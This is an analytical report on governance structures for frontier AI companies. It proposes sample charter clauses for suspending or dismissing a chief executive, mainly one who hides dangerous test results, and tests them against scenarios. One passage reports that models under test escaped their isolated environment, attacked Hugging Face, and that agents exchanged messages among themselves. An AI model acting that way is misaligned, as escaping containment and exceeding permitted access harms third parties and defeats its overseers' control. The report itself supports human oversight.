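A company can neglect safety because its managers put profit first or because they fail to recognise a danger. Weiss (2026), in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, argues that directors with no financial stake help with the first problem but may make the second worse, since they know less about the technology than the founders do. These directors also depend on investors and partners who control the company's money and computing. Weiss adds that founders who fear being replaced may put less effort into research.

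Critics usually say such directors will do too little, but Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, think they may also do too much. In 2021, the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's decided that selling ice cream in Israel conflicted with the company's social mission, and announced that its Israeli licensee would lose its licence. Unilever, the owner, then faced boycotts and lawsuits, and several US states sold its securities. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently, which was the opposite of what the directors wanted.

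Fried and Reiter put OpenAI's 2023 board in the same category, because it nearly wiped out the investors, and afterwards Altman stayed while safety-minded researchers left. They doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused either crisis. They are probably right, but such directors might never dismiss a profitable leader over safety. Two failures are also weak evidence, and Fried and Reiter accept that OpenAI's directors may have had other motives.

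Their preferred protection is a "kill switch" that lets a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians of the mission. They expect investors to use it mainly against guardians who behave unreasonably, since using it when humanity was really at risk would bring public criticism. They were describing Anthropic before it went public, and the founders and employees together now hold the power to overrule its trust.

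Other proposals rely more on the state. Moran Ofir and Ronit Levine-Schnur, in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* (2026), argue that lawmakers should either make a nonprofit's limits on its company enforceable or regulate ordinary companies, accepting that they will dominate AI. Legal scholars, AI experts and former OpenAI employees had asked for something like the first option in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), which urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to preserve nonprofit control of OpenAI.

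*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) asks AI companies to start by publishing who can stop a training run or a release. Each company would name a person, give a date and a measurable record, and show that somebody had used or tested the stop. An outside supervisor with the authority to stop the work would come later, first through a contract and then through a law. The paper calls an untested stop "a claim, not a fact", and the same applies to an untested power to dismiss a leader.

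### Seven sample clauses

The clauses below were written for this report, and no company has adopted them as a set. They assume a Delaware public benefit corporation with seven directors. A five-member trust elects and can remove four of them through its own class of shares. The founders elect the other three, one of whom is the chief executive.

1. **Successor list.** The trust keeps a list of at least three people who have agreed in writing, within the past year, to serve as interim leader. At least one comes from outside management. The chief executive needs the trust's consent to appoint or dismiss the person at the top of the list.
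2. **Suspension.** A committee of the four trust-elected directors can suspend the chief executive by three votes, on written charges. His powers pass immediately to the first available person on the list. The suspension ends after two days unless an outside lawyer confirms that there is evidence for the charges. An investigator chosen in advance reports within 30 days, and the committee must dismiss or reinstate him within 45.
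3. **Dismissal.** The committee can dismiss him by three votes on a listed ground that the investigator has confirmed. Any other dismissal needs five votes of the full board. Either resolution must appoint a named interim or permanent leader who has accepted in writing.
4. **No willing successor.** If nobody on the list will serve, the committee can act anyway. One of its members then runs the company for up to 60 days, with power only to keep it operating and to slow or stop its AI work.
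5. **Interim limits.** An interim leader needs the trust's consent to release a frontier model, expand training or loosen safety rules. Nobody can rehire a dismissed leader until the investigator's findings are public and the trust agrees.
6. **Protection.** For 12 months after a suspension, nobody can reduce the trust's powers or remove a trustee who had already served for a year. The founders promise not to use their votes to change the board while a suspension lasts.
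7. **Continuity.** Planned share sales, retention awards, investors' commitments and computing supply continue for at least six months after a change of leader.

| Clause | Where it would sit | Who could change it | What Delaware law limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor list | Bylaws, with the trust's consent right in the charter | Shareholders, and usually the board; the charter can require the trust's consent too | Little, since bylaws may decide how a company fills a vacant office |
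| Suspension | Charter | The board proposes and shareholders approve; the charter can give the trust a separate vote | The committee can suspend an officer but cannot unseat a director |
| Dismissal | Charter | As for suspension | A court might not enforce a rule that kept a dishonest leader in office |
| No willing successor | Charter | As for suspension | Little; it makes the dismissal clause easier to defend |
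| Interim limits | Bylaws, with the ban on rehiring in the charter | As for the list and for suspension | Outsiders unaware of the limits may still be able to enforce a contract |
| Protection | Trust agreement for the trustees; a voting agreement for the founders | The parties to each agreement, under its terms | Shareholders keep the right to remove directors for cause, and courts can remove a trustee for serious misconduct |
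| Continuity | Contracts with staff, investors and suppliers | Both sides of each contract | Little; California employment law and competition law matter more |

The founders' promise has to be a separate agreement. Under Delaware law, a charter can't simply suspend a majority's right to remove directors, but shareholders may agree in writing how they will vote. The trust owns a share, so it can join that agreement and ask a court to enforce it.

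A committee makes the decisions on suspension because a vote of the full board would be too easy to block. The chief executive shouldn't vote on his own case, and if the other two founder-elected directors always support him, reaching four votes takes all four of the trust's directors. Suppose, as in the earlier example about voting thresholds, that each director is right 70% of the time. All four would then vote to suspend a dangerous leader only 24% of the time. The chance that at least three do is

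4 × 0.7³ × 0.3 + 0.7⁴ ≈ 65%

If an inquiry raises each director's accuracy to 85%, the chance that at least three of the four vote to dismiss a dangerous leader is 89%, and the chance that all four do is 52%. Across both stages, the committee would remove 58% of dangerous leaders, compared with 13% under a rule that required all four votes. It would also dismiss about one safe leader in a thousand. These figures assume that the directors' mistakes are independent, which is optimistic.

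### A leader who hides a dangerous test result

Suppose tests show a new model can plan serious cyberattacks, and the chief executive keeps the result out of the report to the board. An engineer notices and tells the trust. The committee compares the report with the test logs, and three members vote to suspend the chief executive for misleading the board about safety tests, which is a listed ground.

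The first person on the list takes over within the hour and pauses the model. The company tells its staff, investors and suppliers who is in charge and tells them that share sales and contracts will continue. The next day, the outside lawyer confirms that the logs and the report differ. The chief executive replies in writing. The investigator finds that he knew about the result, and the committee dismisses him before day 45. The interim leader stays on while the board searches for a permanent one.

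The clauses conflict over secrecy. Staff will accept the suspension more readily if they see the evidence, but the evidence may be too dangerous to publish, so staff may have to rely on the lawyer's word. A computing supplier might also argue that the hidden danger was a breach of its contract, in which case the continuity terms may not bind the supplier.

The clauses can't ensure that anyone notices a missing result. Anthropic's safety policy, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, required the chief executive and a safety officer to tell the board and the trust about a decision to deploy a model before acting on it. The trust also received reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards. If the leader can edit such reports, sending them to more people doesn't do much to reveal what was left out.

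Directors may also miss a danger that nobody has hidden. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts that staff had noticed AI agents exchanging messages in May. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI has not said whether its safety committee heard any of this at the time. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. A trust that wants to use the suspension clause therefore needs a few technical employees who can read the test logs without asking the chief executive.

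### A board that is mistaken about the facts

Now suppose the chief executive hid nothing. The missing result came from an earlier version of the model, and he had reported it to the board's previous secretary. The committee sees the same mismatch between the logs and the report and suspends him. The lawyer confirms that evidence exists, since the logs and the report do differ.

He finds the old email and sends it with his reply. The investigator checks it and clears him on day 18. Under the clauses as written, he might still stay suspended until day 45 if the committee doesn't want to admit its mistake. The clause should therefore end a suspension three days after an investigator clears the suspended person on every charge, unless five directors vote to extend it.

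On the earlier assumptions, a committee that needs three of four votes would suspend about 8% of the safe leaders it considers if its members err independently. If all four rely on one report, the figure rises to 30%, as in the earlier voting example. If they all then accept the findings of an inquiry that is right 85% of the time, they dismiss 15% of the suspended safe leaders, or 4.5% of all the safe leaders they consider. That is about 45 times the dismissal rate under independent errors, which is a good reason to let the investigator collect evidence from people the accusers never spoke to.

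In this case, the protection clause keeps the trustees safe for a year after a serious mistake, which will anger the staff and the founders. The clause doesn't protect the four directors from the trust, so the trustees can still replace those who acted carelessly. A further exception could end the protection if the investigator finds that a trustee knowingly gave false information.

No clause can restore the relationship between the chief executive and the directors who wrongly suspended him. He may tell them less afterward, and some staff may have left. Weiss's worry about founders' effort applies most strongly at a company that has already suspended an innocent leader. If a suspension triggers retention awards, the company pays them even though the leader returns. If only a dismissal triggers them, the awards do nothing to keep staff during the 45 days when staff are most likely to leave.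 Paying a small part of the award for staying through a suspension seems a reasonable compromise.

### A removing body that an investor or a government has captured

Three trustees can be enough to control the trust. Suppose an investor wins over three of them by promising money to their favourite causes, or a government threatens their employers. The trustees replace the company's four trust-elected directors, and the new committee suspends the chief executive on a weak charge. The trust also controls the successor list and has already put an ally at the top.

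Several clauses now help the wrong side. The interim leader needs the trust's consent to loosen safety rules, and the trust gives it. The founders have promised not to change the board during the suspension, so they can't respond until it ends. The committee's low voting threshold, which was useful against a dangerous leader, makes the takeover easier.

Other clauses slow it down. The outside lawyer may refuse to confirm the charge, which would end the suspension after two days. The committee can't dismiss the chief executive on a listed ground unless the investigator agrees. Trustees have no protection from removal in their first year, so an investor or government can't install new trustees and have them protected immediately. But trustees who have served for years are fully protected, even if an investor or government wins them over.

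Anthropic has a check aimed at this problem. It applies to one of the trust's four board seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. If the trust fills that seat or removes its occupant without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and put it to an employee vote. A captured trust could therefore be sure of only three of the seven board seats, one short of a majority.

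The same check could protect a dangerous leader. If the trustees had to replace reluctant directors before the board would dismiss Dario Amodei, they might need the fourth seat too. His sister, Daniela Amodei, sits on the nominating committee, and the employees who would vote work for him. The check would be safer if an outside body could trigger it and it didn't apply while the board was investigating the chief executive.

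A two-key rule would also help the sample set. The trust's consent would be enough to slow the company down, but loosening safety rules or selling the company after a suspension would require the consent of someone the trust doesn't choose. An attorney general could fill that role at OpenAI. A company without such an overseer might use the directors elected by its founders, though they could then block a sale the company needed to survive.

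The Ben & Jerry's case suggests how capture might look in practice. Unilever spun off its ice cream businesses in 2025 as Magnum, which changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws twice. Magnum imposed the term limits that disqualified the chair and two other directors, and it required directors to sign its own code of conduct. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, which left only the two directors appointed by the owner. Directors have challenged the changes in court. The protection clause should therefore cover eligibility rules and conduct codes as well as outright removal.

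Fried, quoted in Fortune, advises anyone designing such an arrangement to "imagine successors who are not as congenial". Even a careful design can't do much about a government that threatens the company itself. Officials who can cancel its contracts or stop its exports don't need to control the trust, because the directors may give in without being replaced.

### A founder who controls the votes

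The clauses barely work at a company where the founder's votes elect every director. Delaware lets shareholders act by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If the board suspends the founder at nine in the morning, he can replace the directors by ten, and the new board can reinstate him.

The charter can ban written consents and let only the board call special meetings, so the founder has to wait for the annual meeting. A staggered board would give the directors even more time. Delaware courts are familiar with such defences, but the founder has to accept them before the dispute, and he has no obvious reason to.

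He is most likely to agree when he needs something from others. Investors could insist on the clauses before a large funding round, or regulators could require them in return for approving a restructuring, as the attorneys general required other conditions at OpenAI in 2025. Once the clauses are in the charter, he can't delete them alone, because the board has to propose any amendment before shareholders vote on it.

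The clauses work better in the assumed company, where the founders elect only three directors. The chief executive's allies might still claim that there is cause to remove the trust's directors, for example because they acted in secret, and declare the four seats vacant. The trust would then ask a court to decide who is on the board. Delaware has a fast procedure for such disputes, and its judges often order both sides to leave the company's affairs as they are until the court rules. For a week or two, though, employees might receive orders from two people who each claim to be in charge.

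The founders' voting promise would make such a claim harder, but it conflicts with their role as a defence against capture. If the promise lasted as long as the trust wanted, a captured trust could keep the founders powerless by renewing suspensions. The promise should lapse after 60 days and apply only once to the same charges.

### A successor who shares the fault

In the last case, the chief executive hid the test result with the help of the company's president, who is first on the successor list. If the committee suspends only the chief executive, the president takes over and can delete messages or warn other people involved.

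The successor clause needs a rule that skips anyone who took part in the conduct under investigation. The committee would have to apply it within hours, before it knows much, so it could skip anyone who signed the disputed report and have the outside lawyer check the decision within two days. A person skipped by mistake would keep their job and lose only the chance to be interim leader.

This is easier if the company records its safety decisions as Rosenbacke and colleagues propose. Their record would name the person who made each important decision, the people who supplied evidence and anyone who objected beforehand. It would cover choices made long before a release, such as which incidents staff classed as minor. Without one, it could be hard to tell whether the president had approved the omission or only received a copy of the report.

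If everyone in management took part, the committee can turn to the outsider on the list. If that person refuses, a director steps in under the fourth clause. A director who has never run a laboratory could keep it operating for 60 days but would probably lose some of its researchers.

The earlier example of a credible threat shows when this is worth doing. Let S be the expected loss under the successor. With an expected loss L under the present leader, disruption D and added damage R if the removal fails, the removal is worth attempting when the probability that it holds exceeds

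(D + R) / (L − S + R)

Suppose L is 100, D is 20 and R is 60. If the successor reduces the expected loss only to 90, the required probability is greater than one, so the removal can't be worthwhile. Suspending the president as well might raise the disruption, D, to 30 but bring in a successor who reduces the expected loss to 50. The removal would then need an 82% chance of holding, which is demanding but possible.

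Even an honest successor would face the same competitors, and the clauses can't make bad test results any less costly to act on.

### Two alternatives to the clauses

A company could skip most of these provisions and rely on a board that can dismiss the chief executive for any reason, if its directors prepare properly. Market Basket's directors dismissed their chief executive this way in 2025, without a special charter, and the dismissal held. Battilana, Pache and Lemmel-Hay, in *Strengthening Boards to Navigate the Intersection of Profit and Purpose*, likewise argue that companies with both commercial and social aims can succeed if they have effective boards.

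Another possibility is to leave the chief executive in place and control what the company does, through release halts or a public regulator. The table compares these approaches with the sample clauses.

| Case | Sample clauses | Prepared board, unrestricted dismissal | Release halts or a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test result | Work if somebody reports it | Works if somebody reports it, and faster | Can stop the model, but the leader may hide the next result |
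| Mistaken board | Leader probably returns within weeks | Leader may be gone for good | The company loses some time on one release |
| Captured removing body | Slow it down | Allows it to act at once | A regulator can still step in, unless its government is behind the capture |
| Founder controls the votes | Work only if the founder agreed to them or elects a minority of the board | Founder replaces the board | A regulator's order binds the founder too |
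| Successor shares the fault | Skip to an outsider | Depends on what the directors notice | Apply to whoever is in charge |

The chief executive's lawyers can contest every clause in the sample set, and a missed deadline or a badly drafted charge can lead to a court case. Much of the set is also preparation that a good board would do anyway, such as keeping a successor list and choosing an investigator.

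But a board can't arrange everything by itself. Investors and suppliers won't sign continuity terms over a weekend, and a founder who expects to be dismissed won't promise not to interfere with the board. Market Basket's directors didn't need such a promise because the majority shareholders supported them. A company whose majority shareholders support the board could probably manage with only the successor list and the suspension procedure, but one with a powerful founder also needs the other provisions. It needs them in place before the present directors leave, because their successors may be less careful.

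Halts have a better record than dismissals at AI companies, though a short one. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee acted, so the delays may have been minor. Still, by using its power, the committee has passed part of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues set.

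A power to halt releases would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, because the models involved were still in testing. The power also has to cover training and internal use, and somebody has to be able to monitor both.

A leader can also secretly ignore a halt. In the earlier example, a halt has a total expected loss of 45 if the leader obeys and 105 if he ignores it. An attempted removal with an 80% chance of holding has an expected loss of 52, so the halt is better only if the directors are at least 88% sure that he will obey. They could easily be that sure of an honest leader who disagrees with them about a model, but hardly of one who has already hidden a test result.

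Fried and Reiter point out that if one or two companies give up a dangerous but profitable project, the others will rush to take it over. Preventing this requires regulators to set a rule for the whole industry, since neither dismissal nor an internal halt can do it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that such rules may not need a huge public agency, because so few companies build the most advanced models. It also argues that a third party has to help these companies share safety information, since direct cooperation between competitors could break competition law.

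A dishonest leader can mislead a regulator that relies on the company's own reports, just as they can mislead a board. The regulator might discover the deception through inspections, and could then fine the company or stop its work. But unless the law lets the regulator remove executives, as US bank regulators can, someone inside the company still has to decide whether the leader should stay in charge.
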